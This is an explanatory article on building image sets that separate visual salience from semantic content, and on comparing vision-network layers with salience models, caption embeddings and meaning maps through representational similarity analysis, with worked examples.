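# Image datasets that separate visual salience from semantic content in tests of vision models

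## Why salience and meaning are hard to tell apart in photographs

Researchers who study vision models often want to know which properties of an image a given part of the neural network encodes. This is hard to tell from ordinary photographs, because several properties tend to occur in the same place. Suppose a photograph shows a red bus on a grey street, and one layer of the network (one stage of its computation) responds strongly to the region with the bus. The layer could be responding to the contrast between red and grey (salience), the category "bus" (meaning), or both. More photographs of red buses would not show which, but a photograph of a grey bus in fog or a red tarpaulin on the same street would help. Image sets that separate visual salience from semantic content supply many such cases.

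Visual salience is how strongly a part of an image stands out from its surroundings in simple properties such as colour, brightness and orientation. It depends only on this contrast, so a tarpaulin can be as salient as a bus. Semantic content consists of the object categories, the kind of scene and the relations among things that an image depicts. A bus at a stop and a bus lying on its side may have the same colours and outline, but the two scenes mean very different things.

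### How far the two coincide

Most of the evidence on the overlap between salience and meaning comes from research on human vision. In *Interesting objects are visually salient*, Elazary and Itti (2008) took 24,863 photographs in which people had outlined objects by hand, and ran a model that computes salience without using information about objects. The most salient location fell inside an outlined object in 43% of the images, compared with 21% expected by chance. At least one of the three most salient locations fell inside an outlined object in 76% of images, compared with 43% by chance. The overlap is greater than chance but partial, since the most salient location lay outside every outlined object in more than half of the photographs.

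A more direct measure compares a scene's salience map with its meaning map, which is built from people's ratings of small patches. *Meaning Guides Attention during Real-World Scene Description* (Henderson, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) compared the two for 30 scenes and reported that, on average, one map accounted for 70% of the variation in the other. Part of that figure was an artefact, because both kinds of map had values of zero around the edges of the picture. Without the edges, the share fell to 45%, which is still enough to mislead anyone who measures only salience or only meaning.

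Photographers cause some of the overlap. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2025) point out in *Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding* that photographers usually place the most important person or object where it is both central and salient, and that most image collections reflect this. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2014) deliberately gathered 700 images that mostly contained several dominant objects for *Predicting human gaze beyond pixels*, and still found that 33% of viewers' fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) fell within the central 11% of the picture. Position in the frame is therefore a third property, correlated with both salience and meaning.

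The overlap between salience and meaning can also make salience seem to guide the eye more than it does. When viewers in the study by Henderson and colleagues described possible actions in each scene, salience on its own accounted for 34% of the variation in where they looked, and meaning for 46%. After the researchers removed what the two maps shared, meaning still explained 17% and salience only 4%, which was not statistically significant.

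This difficulty has led researchers to disagree over the same data. Einhäuser, Spain and Perona (2008) recorded gaze on 93 photographs and asked viewers to name the objects they had seen. *The impact of attentional, linguistic, and visual features during object naming* reports that maps of the named objects predicted fixations with a score of 65.1%, against 57.8% for a salience model, where 50% is chance. Borji, Sihite and Itti (2013) re-analysed the recordings in *Objects do not predict fixations better than early saliency* and disputed the conclusion.

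Faces and text both attract the eye strongly. More than a quarter of the fixations on labelled objects that Xu and colleagues recorded landed on faces, and text came second to faces among the semantic attributes in their model of gaze. But not every face is salient in colour and contrast. *How does gaze to faces support face-to-face interaction?* reviews several studies in which low-level salience failed to predict the preference for faces and eyes, though some evidence from videotaped faces points the other way. Linka, Sensoy and colleagues (2023), in *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults*, found that adults look at text far more than five-year-olds do, and that low-level salience does not explain the difference.

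If salience and meaning overlap only partly, a researcher could select photographs in which the most salient regions are not the most meaningful ones. *An Eye Tracking Investigation of Developmental Change in Bottom-up Attention Orienting* took this approach, using six photographs in which a face was the most salient spot and six in which it was not. The experimenters roughly matched the two groups for layout, complexity and face size, but acknowledged that they could not perfectly control every image property. Groups of selected photographs always differ in some other way, which is the main reason for altering images instead of only sorting them.

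### Two meanings of "saliency map"

The term "saliency map" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. In vision science, it is a map that gives each location in an image a value for how much it stands out, and a program can compute one without a classifier. In machine learning, the term often refers to a map of the pixels that influenced a network's output, for which "attribution map" is a clearer name. *Saliency Prediction in the Deep Learning Era* (Borji, 2018) distinguishes the two lines of research and notes that salience models have shifted from locating conspicuous regions towards predicting eye movements. *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes* (Henderson, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) warns that this shift causes confusion, because a model that predicts gaze well may do so by recognising faces and objects. *Vision toolkit part 3. Scanpaths and derived representations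 for gaze behavior characterization* (Laborde, Roques and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in a third sense, for a smoothed record of where people looked.

An attribution map might show that the pixels of the red bus raised the network's score for "bus", but it cannot show whether the color or the object was responsible, because both occupy the same pixels. Such maps may also be unfaithful to the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which attribution methods produced convincing pictures that were only weakly related to the computation they were meant to explain.

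### Layers, architectures and training

Each layer of a network uses the numbers from the layer before it to compute new ones, called activations. The pattern of activations that an image produces in a layer is that layer's representation of the image. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, while later ones respond more to shapes and object categories, so the relative influence of salience and meaning may differ from layer to layer.

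Most experiments on this subject use ResNets or vision transformers (ViTs). A ResNet is a convolutional network, which applies small filters at every position of the image. Each value in an early layer therefore depends only on a small neighbourhood, while values in later layers depend on wider areas. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. Every token can exchange information with every other, however far apart their patches are. Many ViTs also have a CLS token, which represents no patch and gathers information from the whole image for the final answer.

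Salience depends largely on local contrast, so Opiełka, Loke and Scholte (2024) suggest in *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced* that ResNets may be predisposed towards salience. Their study is the most direct attempt so far to separate salience from semantic content inside vision networks.

The standard way to train a vision network is to show it labelled photographs, often from a collection called ImageNet, and adjust it until it assigns the right category. CLIP instead trains an image network together with a text network, so that an image and its written description end up with similar representations. A description can include far more detail than a category, such as that a bus is waiting at a stop in the rain. Both ResNets and ViTs can be trained either way, so researchers can compare designs and training methods separately. But CLIP's training set is also much larger, at around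 400 million images compared with 1.5 million for ImageNet according to Opiełka and colleagues, so any difference between the training methods could come from the amount or variety of the data as well as from the use of language.

Neither method forces a network to separate salience from meaning. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports experiments with artificial images in which two features predicted the label equally well. The trained models favoured one feature, generally the one that was easier to read out before training. Sometimes an easy feature that predicted the label poorly suppressed a harder one that predicted it better. If most buses in a training set are red, a network may therefore rely on colour, shape or a mixture of the two, and researchers cannot tell which from its accuracy on similar photographs.

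### The logic of a crossed design

A crossed design is a set of images that pairs every level of one factor with every level of the other. For example, an object added to a photograph of a street may or may not stand out, and may or may not fit the meaning of the scene, which gives four versions of the same photograph.

| | Meaning stays similar | Meaning becomes different |
|---|---|---|
| **Addition does not stand out** | Control: a dull grey car | Meaning only: a dull grey sofa |
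| **Addition stands out** | Salience only: a bright yellow car | Both: a bright yellow sofa |

The control version is necessary because any addition covers part of the picture and creates new edges. Without it, researchers could mistake the effect of altering the image for an effect of salience. Opiełka and colleagues built their dataset this way, pasting smaller photographs into larger ones.

Let *d* be the amount by which a layer's response departs from its response to the unaltered photograph. Two subtractions isolate the factors:

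- effect of salience, with meaning held similar = *d*(salience only) − *d*(control)
- effect of meaning, with salience held low = *d*(meaning only) − *d*(control)

The "both" version shows whether the two effects simply add up. If they do, salience makes the same difference whether or not the meaning has changed. If they do not, there is an interaction, and its size is

[*d*(both) − *d*(meaning only)] − [*d*(salience only) − *d*(control)].

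Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* is 2 for the control, 5 for salience only and 6 for meaning only. Salience then adds 3 and meaning adds 4, so simple addition predicts 9 for the "both" version. A measured value of 12 would be an interaction of 3, meaning that the yellow sofa disturbs the layer more than the separate effects of its colour and its oddity would predict. A measured value of 6 would mean that salience makes no further difference once the meaning has changed, although a measure that has nearly reached its maximum can also produce this shortfall.

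In a study of gaze, *Fixations on objects in natural scenes*, 't Hart, Schmidt and colleagues (2013) chose two objects in each photograph, an important one that earlier viewers had often named as characteristic of the scene and an unimportant one that they had rarely named. In the main version of the experiment, 20 people viewed 70 scenes in which the researchers had raised the brightness contrast of one object, the other, or neither. When neither was altered, an average of 2.74 out of four viewers named the important object and 1.29 named the unimportant one. Raising the unimportant object's contrast led viewers to name it about as often as the important one, but raising the important object's contrast did not lead more viewers to name it. This interaction makes it hard to treat salience and meaning as wholly separate, because a change in contrast altered what people considered the scene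 to be about.

Crossing two factors does not balance the images' other properties. 't Hart and colleagues found no difference in their objects' size or distance from the centre, but in the half of the scenes where they could draw a clean box around both objects, the important ones were lower in the picture. A controlled image set does not always need all four versions. Murlidaran and Eckstein made 18 pairs of scenes in which a small alteration changed what was going on while the saliency map stayed nearly the same. Such pairs can isolate an effect of meaning, but they cannot show whether that effect depends on salience, because salience barely varies within a pair.

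### Present, disturbed and used

Results from controlled images can support three different claims about a layer. The weakest is that information is present, so someone with access to the layer's activations could work out whether the bus is red. Researchers often test this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. Another is that the layer's representation shifts when the colour or the category changes in the image. The most demanding is that the network uses the information, so altering it inside the layer would change the output.

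Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show how much the information present in a model's activations can differ from the information the model uses. They trained a 12-layer ViT to count black shapes in artificial images, which it did without error. They then ran it on two versions of an image, one with two shapes and one with a shape removed, and copied the activation of a single token from one run into the other. If the model's count changed, that activation had influenced the answer.

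In the middle layers, copying the token of a shape that appeared in both versions switched the answer from one to two, even though a probe recovered the total count poorly from such tokens. In the final layers, the probe read the count from the same kind of token with over 90% accuracy, but copying the token didn't change the answer. The count was readable from the CLS token by the middle layers, but that token affected the answer only in the last ones. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images, in one network and on a very simple task. This is enough to show that what a probe can read from a token may not match the token's effect on the answer, but too little to estimate how common the mismatch is.

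Hu and colleagues describe a parallel in the human brain, where researchers can decode an object's category from wide areas of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

Tests that alter an image fall between showing that a layer contains information and showing that the model uses it. Opiełka and colleagues describe their results with altered images as causal effects, which is right in one sense, because changing the image changed the layer's representation. But this measurement doesn't show whether the effect reaches the model's output, which they tested separately by measuring classification accuracy. Even a drop in accuracy wouldn't show which layer was responsible, since a change to the image affects every layer at once.

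A weak signal of salience in one layer needs as much caution as a strong one, because the network's answers may still depend on salience. *Representation biases* (2025) argues that representations can favour some features over others, so an analysis of them may miss features that matter to a system's behaviour unless the researcher already knows what to look for.

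## How salience and semantic content are measured

To fill the four cells of a crossed design, researchers need one measure of whether an addition stands out and another of whether it changes the picture's meaning. Errors in either measure can put images in the wrong cell. Suppose a salience measure gives high values to faces even when they are dim. A researcher who uses it to choose "salience only" images will select many faces, and a layer that responds strongly to those images may be responding to the faces instead of to contrast.

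### Salience as local contrast

Opiełka and colleagues measured salience with a model that Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998) introduced in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*. The model compares each place in an image with its surroundings in intensity, colour and orientation, and combines the results into one salience map. It contains no information about objects and needs no training.

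The program first makes a series of smaller copies of the image, called a pyramid. It makes each copy by blurring the previous one and halving its width and height. The nine levels run from the full-size image (level 0) to a copy with 1/256 of its width (level 8), so a pixel at a high level covers a large area of the original.

Next, the program subtracts coarse copies from finer ones. A pixel in a fine copy (the centre) gives the value of a small spot, and the corresponding pixel in a coarse copy (the surround) gives the average of a wider area around it. If the two differ greatly, the spot stands out. The program takes centres from levels 2, 3 and 4 and pairs each with the surrounds three and four levels higher, which gives six pairs sensitive to spots of different sizes.

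For intensity, the value of a pixel is the mean of its red, green and blue values. Each of the six intensity maps is

*I*(*c*, *s*) = |*I*(*c*) ⊖ *I*(*s*)|,

where *c* is the level of the centre, *s* is the level of the surround, and ⊖ means enlarging the coarse copy to the size of the fine one and subtracting it pixel by pixel. Because of the absolute value, a dark spot on a bright background counts as much as a bright spot on a dark one.

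For colour, the program divides red, green and blue by intensity to separate hue from brightness, and ignores colour in very dark areas, where people cannot see it. Six maps then measure contrast between red and green, and another six measure contrast between blue and yellow. For orientation, filters measure the strength of edges at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees in each part of the image, and the program again subtracts surround from centre to produce 24 maps. A vertical post in front of horizontal railings scores highly on these maps, but one vertical railing among many does not.

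The program gives more weight to maps with one distinctive peak, because adding the 42 maps together unweighted could hide an object that stands out in only a few of them. This step is called normalisation. The program rescales each map to a fixed range with maximum *M*, calculates the average *m* of all the other local peaks, and multiplies the whole map by (*M* − *m*)². If *M* is 10, the multiplier is 64 when the other peaks average 2, but only 1 when they average 9. A red bus therefore contributes much more to the final map when it is among grey cars than when it is in a row of red buses.

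Finally, the program adds the normalised maps within each group to get one map for intensity, one for colour and one for orientation, all at 1/16 of the original width. It normalises these three again (written *N*) and averages them:

*S* = ⅓ [*N*(intensity) + *N*(colour) + *N*(orientation)].

For a 640 by 480 pixel image, the result is a 40 by 30 map of salience values. The full model also simulates how attention moves from one peak to the next, but building an image set requires only the map.

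Itti and Koch (2001) stress in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* that salience depends critically on the surrounding context. In this model, the context includes the whole picture, because normalisation compares each peak with all the others, so pasting a bright object into one corner can lower the relative salience of something in the opposite corner.

On artificial displays where one item differed from all the others in colour, intensity, orientation or size, the model always selected that item first, however many other items there were. When an item was unique only in its combination of features, such as a red horizontal bar among red vertical bars and green horizontal ones, the model took longer to find it as the number of bars grew. Itti and colleagues report similar results for people. But the model can't register anything for which it has no feature map, such as motion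 or a T-shaped junction of lines, so people may find an item conspicuous even when the model gives it a low value.

In photographs, most of the places that the model selected were objects of interest, such as faces, flags, people, buildings and vehicles. The model has no information about objects, so this must be because salience and meaning overlap in photographs. A controlled image set can remove that overlap, but only if the salience measure does not use information about objects. Otherwise, a bus and a tarpaulin with the same contrast would receive different salience values.

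Henderson and colleagues used a later contrast model, GBVS, to measure salience in their comparisons with meaning maps. The model, which Harel, Koch and Perona describe in *Graph-Based Visual Saliency*, replaces the subtraction of surround from centre with a random walk. An imaginary walker moves around a feature map, stepping most often to nearby points with different values. A point's activation is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. A second walk then concentrates the activation at the map's highest peaks.

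Harel and colleagues tested GBVS on 749 versions of 108 greyscale photographs of nature. It achieved 98% of the score obtained by predicting one viewer's fixations from other viewers' fixations, while the older contrast algorithms achieved 84%. Part of this advantage comes from a bias towards the centre. Points in the middle of a picture have more close neighbours, so GBVS gives them higher values even if the picture is uniform. Adding the same bias to the older algorithms closed between 20% and 90% of the gap, depending on the algorithm. This bias makes GBVS less suitable for a crossed image set, since photographers tend to put important things in the centre.

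### Salience learned from eye movements

Other models learn from recordings of where people look. A well-known example is DeepGaze II, which Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2016) built on VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects. They left VGG-19 unchanged and trained only a small readout network on top of it.

At each location, the readout network combines 2,560 activations from five late stages of VGG-19 into one score. It processes each location separately, so it can only combine features that VGG-19 already provides and cannot learn to detect new shapes. The model then blurs the scores, adds a general preference for the centre of the picture, and converts the result into the probability that a viewer will look at each location.

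To measure how much the object features contribute, Kümmerer, Wallis and colleagues trained a second model, ICF ("intensity contrast features"), in *Understanding Low- and High-Level Contributions to Fixation Prediction*. ICF has the same readout network, but its input is 30 simple maps that give the local average and local contrast of one brightness channel and two colour channels at each of five scales. The researchers trained both models in the same way on the same data, so differences between their predictions come from the features.

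The models were scored on how well they predicted where people looked in 1,003 photographs. A score of 0% matches a prediction based only on people's tendency to look at the centre, and 100% matches a prediction of one viewer's fixations from those of other viewers. DeepGaze II scored 80%, ICF 37% and an implementation of the 1998 model 19%. ICF still predicted fixations better than DeepGaze II for 94 of the photographs, so simple contrast does help to explain where people look.

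The model that predicts gaze most accurately is not the best measure of salience for a crossed design, because people also look at things for their meaning. In one photograph, ICF gave high values to skin against a dark background, whether it belonged to a face or a hand. DeepGaze II gave high values only to the face, which is where people looked. In another, a padlock lay across the page of a book. DeepGaze II predicted that people would look at the printed text, but they looked at the high-contrast padlock, as ICF had predicted.

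These examples show why DeepGaze II cannot measure salience independently of meaning. It can give two regions with similar contrast very different values because of what they depict. If researchers used it to select additions that stand out, they would tend to select faces and text, and "salience only" images would differ from the controls in meaning as well. Testing networks against DeepGaze II could also be circular, because VGG-19 learned its features from object labels, as did many of the networks that researchers want to test. A layer of a ResNet could resemble DeepGaze II's maps because both depend on object features, and a researcher could mistake the resemblance for evidence that the layer encodes salience.

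ICF is a better candidate, but semantic content can still influence its predictions. Its features don't represent objects, but its readout network learned from fixations, many of which land on faces, so it can learn to favour colours and contrasts that often accompany faces. Kümmerer and colleagues note that ICF can predict fixations on faces when a face coincides with a particular local intensity or contrast.

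Some researchers also object to treating good predictions as an explanation of attention. Henderson and colleagues argue that people do not learn where to look by studying records of other people's fixations, so it is unclear how much models trained on those records can tell us about human vision. *Selecting Maximally-Predictive Deep Features to Explain What Drives Fixations in Free-Viewing*, by the developers of DeepGaze II, similarly acknowledges that models of this kind are "mainly black boxes".

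A good contrast measure may not need training on fixations. *Meaning maps and saliency models based on deep convolutional neural networks* (Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues, 2021) compared several models on 36 everyday scenes, using a score that does not reward a preference for the centre and where chance is 0.5. AWS, a contrast model not trained on fixations, had a median score of 0.75, compared with 0.79 for DeepGaze II, 0.74 for ICF and 0.64 for GBVS. AWS and GBVS scored differently even though both start from simple features such as colour and edge orientation, so researchers who say they have "controlled for salience" may have controlled for different things.

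### Applying a salience measure to new images

A controlled image set contains pictures unlike those used to develop the salience measure. Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025) studied this mismatch for fixation-trained models in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, using five large collections of photographs with recorded eye movements. Their model, which outperformed earlier ones on three public benchmarks at the time, combines features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

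When the researchers trained the model on one collection and tested it on another, its advantage over a simple preference for the centre was more than 40% smaller than when they trained it on all five collections. Training on the more varied images of the four other collections still left 58% of this loss. Adjusting fewer than 20 parameters to suit the new collection, with the rest of the model fixed, recovered 76% of the remaining loss. About 50 images were enough for most of this improvement.

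Those few numbers control the preference for the centre, how widely fixations scatter around an object, how much more the most salient things count than the rest, and how much weight patterns of different sizes receive. Size matters both as a share of the picture and as the visual angle the object covers. On average, the preference for the centre and the weighting of sizes accounted for most of the recovery, although their importance varied between collections. The settings also changed with how long people viewed each picture.

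The problem was most severe for SALICON, a dataset that recorded online workers' mouse movements over the pictures instead of their eye movements. With average settings, the model predicted slightly worse than a preference for the centre alone, scoring −0.03 bits per fixation (a measure of how much the picture's content improves the prediction). Adjusting its settings raised the score to 0.26, close to the 0.31 of a model trained on SALICON.

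Kümmerer and colleagues think that most of these settings depend more on the experimental conditions than on the pictures. If so, a map trained on fixations describes where people look when they view a picture of a certain size for a certain time. A vision network has no viewing distance or viewing time, so there is no obvious way to choose the settings when testing its layers.

An untrained contrast model avoids this difficulty, but its fixed settings also affect the result. The 1998 model defines its centres and surrounds in pixels, so enlarging a picture changes which contrasts it detects. Computing the map at about the network's input size is a sensible precaution.

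It is also unclear how well any of these measures handles edited pictures. The 2025 study mainly used natural photographs, and even there the model underestimated the salience of simple patterns and abstract drawings and overestimated the salience of some background objects. A photograph with a rectangle pasted into it is less like what people ordinarily see. Researchers could check the salience values directly by timing how long people take to find the addition.

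### Semantic content as labels and captions

The simplest measure of semantic content is a list of the object categories in an image. These labels are easy to interpret and contain no information about brightness or contrast, but they are coarse. A bus at a stop and a bus lying on its side have the same label. A car and a banana also count as equally different from a bus, unless researchers add a measure of similarity between categories.

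Photographs with several objects are also harder to score, because researchers must decide which labels count as correct. Opiełka and colleagues used images from COCO, a public collection of photographs that often show several kinds of object. In their classification test, they counted a network as correct if any of its top five guesses matched any labelled object. They also had to map ImageNet's categories to COCO's, and corrected some of the mismatches by hand.

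For their main measure of meaning, they used captions instead. Five people had each written a caption for every COCO photograph. A program called the Universal Sentence Encoder turned each caption into a list of 512 numbers, known as an embedding, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings should receive similar lists. The researchers averaged the five lists, which reduces the influence of any one person's wording, and compared photographs by cosine distance:

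distance(*x*, *y*) = 1 − (*x* · *y*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*y*‖).

Here *x* · *y* means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and ‖*x*‖ is the square root of *x* · *x*. For example, the distance between the two-number lists (3, 1) and (1, 3) is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. The distance between (3, 1) and (6, 2) is 0 because their numbers are in the same proportion.

Opiełka and colleagues applied the same formula to saliency maps, treating each map as one long list of values. The result reflects changes in where salience lies, but not a uniform increase across the picture. Two pictures of the same bus, one with the bus on the left and the other with it on the right, could therefore have almost identical captions but very different saliency maps.

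Captions are more detailed than labels, but a person describing a street in one sentence will probably not mention the litter bin, the trees or the pattern of the paving. If a layer encodes these things, a comparison with captions will underestimate the layer's semantic content. The sentence encoder may also lose information, such as who is doing what to whom.

Salience can also affect the captions. Writers may mention a bus because it is bright red, and may call it "red". In the gaze study by 't Hart and colleagues, viewers named an unimportant object more often after the researchers had raised its contrast, which gives some support to this concern. Opiełka and colleagues describe salience and semantic similarity as overlapping very little, which is true of how they calculate the two measures. But people wrote the captions after looking at the pictures, so salience may have influenced what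 they noticed.

The distance between captions is also a limited measure for pasted images, because the captions describe the original photographs separately and nobody describes the combined picture. It can show that a photograph of a kitchen differs in meaning from a photograph of a beach, but not how a viewer would interpret a small kitchen inside a beach scene.

### Meaning maps

A caption embedding describes the whole picture but doesn't show where the meaning is. Henderson and colleagues developed meaning maps to show this by giving every location a value for meaning, in the same format as a saliency map.

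Pedziwiatr and colleagues followed that procedure and published the details. They divided each photograph, 688 pixels wide, into overlapping circular patches of two sizes. The fine patches were 107 pixels across, about 16% of the picture's width, and the coarse ones were 247 pixels across, about 36%. Three online workers rated how meaningful each patch was on a six-point scale, without seeing the rest of the scene.

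The researchers then averaged the ratings wherever patches overlapped and assigned the averages to the centres of the patches. They fitted one smooth surface through these points for the fine patches and another for the coarse patches. The mean of the two surfaces, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the meaning map.

Rating patches takes considerable effort. The published counts work out to 120 fine and 48 coarse patches per photograph, or 504 ratings with three raters per patch. At that rate, the 1,150 original photographs in Opiełka and colleagues' dataset would need about 580,000 ratings, whereas COCO already supplies captions.

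A meaning map shows how much meaning each part of an image has, but not what that meaning is. A face and a road sign could both receive the highest rating, so two photographs of entirely different things may have similar maps. Meaning maps therefore cannot replace labels or captions in deciding whether something added to a scene fits it.

Because raters see only isolated patches, the maps leave out context. A patch showing a shoe looks much the same whether the shoe is on a bathroom sink or in a hallway, although a shoe is much odder on a sink. Henderson and colleagues call the ratings "context-free" and suggest that raters could instead judge each patch in relation to its scene. Raters may also give higher scores to patches with clear structure and strong contrast. Pedziwiatr and colleagues dispute that the maps measure meaning at all.

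The table compares the measures by what goes into them, what they produce and how the other factor is likely to affect them.

| Measure | Input | Output | Likely contamination by the other factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itti, Koch and Niebur's model | An image | A salience value for each location | None built in, but salient places in photographs often contain objects |
| GBVS | An image | A salience value for each location | Little built in, but it favours the centre, where important things often are |
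| ICF | An image, with a readout trained on fixations | The probability of a fixation at each location | Moderate: it can learn colours and contrasts that accompany faces |
| DeepGaze II | An image, object-recognition features and a readout trained on fixations | The probability of a fixation at each location | Strong: it responds to faces, text and other objects |
| Category labels | People's lists of the objects in an image | One or more categories for the image | Slight: people may overlook inconspicuous objects |
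| Averaged caption embeddings | Five written captions | 512 numbers for the whole image | Moderate: writers may favour conspicuous things and mention their colours |
| Meaning maps | Ratings of isolated patches | A meaning value for each location | Moderate to strong: raters may favour patches with clear structure and contrast |

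## How a layer is compared with salience and semantic content

A layer's activations, a saliency map and a caption embedding are all lists of numbers, but the lists have different lengths and their entries mean different things, so a caption's 512 numbers can't be matched one by one to the units of a ResNet. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Opiełka and colleagues used, avoids this problem by comparing distances between images. If a layer encodes meaning, photographs with more similar captions should produce more similar activations.

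The method comes from neuroscience. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) credits it to a 2008 paper by Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini and suggests that its most powerful use may be comparing different systems, such as two species, or a brain and an artificial network.

### From activations to a correlation

The researcher first shows the network *N* images and records the layer's activations for each one as a list, *a*. The researcher then computes the cosine distance between the lists for every pair of images *i* and *j*, using the same formula as for the caption embeddings. These distances fill an *N* × *N* table called a dissimilarity matrix. Its diagonal contains only zeros, because each image is at distance 0 from itself, and the half below the diagonal repeats the half above it, because the distance from *i* to *j* equals the distance from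 *j* to *i*. The researcher therefore keeps only the upper triangle, which consists of the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal. Four images give 6 entries, and the 1,150 photographs that Opiełka and colleagues used give 660,675.

The same procedure turns the saliency maps into a salience matrix and the caption embeddings into a semantic matrix. All three matrices now list the same pairs of images in the same order, so the researcher can correlate the layer's matrix with each of the others. Opiełka and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, ρ, which replaces the distances in each matrix with their ranks, from smallest to largest, and then calculates an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks:

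ρ = covariance of the ranks / (standard deviation of one set × standard deviation of the other).

Tied distances share the average of their ranks. The result is 1 if the two matrices order the pairs identically, −1 if they order them in reverse, and 0 if there is no consistent relation. Only the order matters, so the distances can have different ranges, such as 0.2 to 0.9 for captions and 0.01 to 0.05 for a layer.

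However, the choice of distance can change the order. Two images with the activations (11, 10) and (10, 11) have a cosine distance of 0.0045. Subtracting 10 from every activation leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine distance is 1. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which subtracting the average activation changed which conditions looked most alike.

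### A layer that ignores salience

A crossed set might contain four images: a salient dog, a plain dog, a salient car and a plain car. If a layer has only one unit for dogs and one for cars, and does not respond to salience, both dogs produce the activations (1, 0) and both cars produce (0, 1). The semantic matrix gives two images a distance of 0 if they share a category and 1 otherwise, and the salience matrix does the same for salience level.

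| Pair of images | Layer | Semantic matrix | Salience matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salient dog, plain dog | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Salient dog, salient car | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Salient dog, plain car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain dog, salient car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain dog, plain car | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Salient car, plain car | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The layer's correlation with the semantic matrix is 1, as it should be. Its correlation with the salience matrix is −0.5, even though the layer contains no information about salience.

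Each column averages 4/6, or 2/3. The layer and salience columns are both 1 in two of the six rows, so their covariance is 2/6 − (2/3)² = −1/9. Each column has a variance of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so the correlation is (−1/9) / (2/9) = −1/2. Ranking the distances first doesn't change the result, because each column contains only two values.

The negative value arises because no two of these images match in both category and salience, so a pair that shares one must differ in the other. Each image matches itself in both, but RSA leaves out these comparisons, which lie on the diagonal.

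Adding more images to each cell supplies some perfect matches. With *m* images per cell, there are 4*m* images and 2*m*(4*m* − 1) pairs. Of these pairs, 4*m*² differ in category, 4*m*² differ in salience, and 2*m*² differ in both. As shares of all pairs, these are:

- different in category: *p* = 2*m*/(4*m* − 1), and the same for salience
- different in both: *q* = *m*/(4*m* − 1)

The correlation between the semantic and salience matrices is then

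(*q* − *p*²) / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = −*m* / [2*m*(2*m* − 1)] = −1 / [2(2*m* − 1)].

This is −0.5 for one image per cell, about −0.17 for two and about −0.03 for ten. With hundreds of images per cell, the effect is negligible. But it returns in full if the researcher averages the activations within each cell before calculating distances, because the averages again form a set of four.

The salience and semantic matrices can therefore be correlated even when the images are balanced, so researchers should calculate this correlation before interpreting either comparison. If a layer is related to salience only through meaning, its expected correlation with salience is roughly its correlation with meaning multiplied by the correlation between the two matrices. In the example, that is 1 × −0.5 = −0.5.

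Opiełka and colleagues found negative correlations with salience in early ResNet layers and interpreted them as suppression of salience. They used ordinary photographs without a crossed design and do not report the correlation between their salience and semantic matrices. Meaning is unlikely to explain the negative values by itself, because these early layers encoded little of it. If a layer's correlation with meaning were 0.1, even a strong correlation of −0.5 between the matrices would produce a correlation with salience of only −0.05. Other properties, such as fine texture or overall brightness, could contribute if images that differ more in those properties tend to differ less in salience.

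It is also unclear why suppression would make the correlation negative. If a layer removed all information about salience, the correlation would be about 0, as long as nothing else the layer encoded was related to salience. If it instead responded less wherever the image was more salient, the correlation would often be positive. For example, two images with the saliency maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) would produce the activations (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are just as far apart as the maps. A negative correlation means that images whose saliency maps differ more tend to produce more similar activations. Suppression might contribute to that pattern, but raising the contrast at one location and checking whether the layer's response there falls would test for suppression more directly.

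### Scoring the effect of a distractor

To measure how a pasted-in image affects a layer, Opiełka and colleagues calculated RSA twice. The baseline compares the layer's matrix for the unaltered photographs, *D*ₐ, with the salience or semantic matrix of the same photographs, *D*ₓ. The second calculation uses the layer's matrix for the photographs with distractors, *D*ₐ′, but keeps *D*ₓ unchanged:

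baseline RSA = ρ(*D*ₐ, *D*ₓ)

RSA with distractor = ρ(*D*ₐ′, *D*ₓ)

ΔRSA = |RSA with distractor − baseline RSA|.

A layer unaffected by the distractor should represent the photograph as before, which would make ΔRSA zero. Each layer gets one salience score and one semantic score for each of the four kinds of distractor.

The vertical bars mark an absolute value, so ΔRSA does not show whether the correlation rose or fell. Suppose a layer's baseline correlation with salience is −0.10. ΔRSA is 0.10 whether a distractor moves the correlation to 0, which removes the layer's negative relation to the original saliency maps, or to −0.20, which strengthens it.

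Taking the absolute value can also hide a difference between the salient distractor and the control. If the control distractor lowers a correlation by 0.04 and the salient distractor raises it by 0.04, both have a ΔRSA of 0.04, so subtracting one from the other shows no effect of salience, even though the signed changes differ by 0.08. Random variation can also raise the average ΔRSA above zero when the distractors have no systematic effect, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. Reporting the signed change alongside the absolute one would solve this.

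A distractor can change a layer's activations even when ΔRSA is zero, because it could move some pairs of images apart and others closer together without changing the overall correlation. Researchers can check for this by calculating the distance between each photograph's activations with and without its distractor.

### Separating overlapping influences

If the salience and semantic matrices are correlated, partial correlation can estimate how the layer relates to salience once the relation to meaning is removed. Let *r*ₗₛ be the correlation between layer and salience, *r*ₗₘ the correlation between layer and meaning, and *r*ₛₘ the correlation between salience and meaning. The partial correlation is

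(*r*ₗₛ − *r*ₗₘ *r*ₛₘ) / √[(1 − *r*ₗₘ²)(1 − *r*ₛₘ²)].

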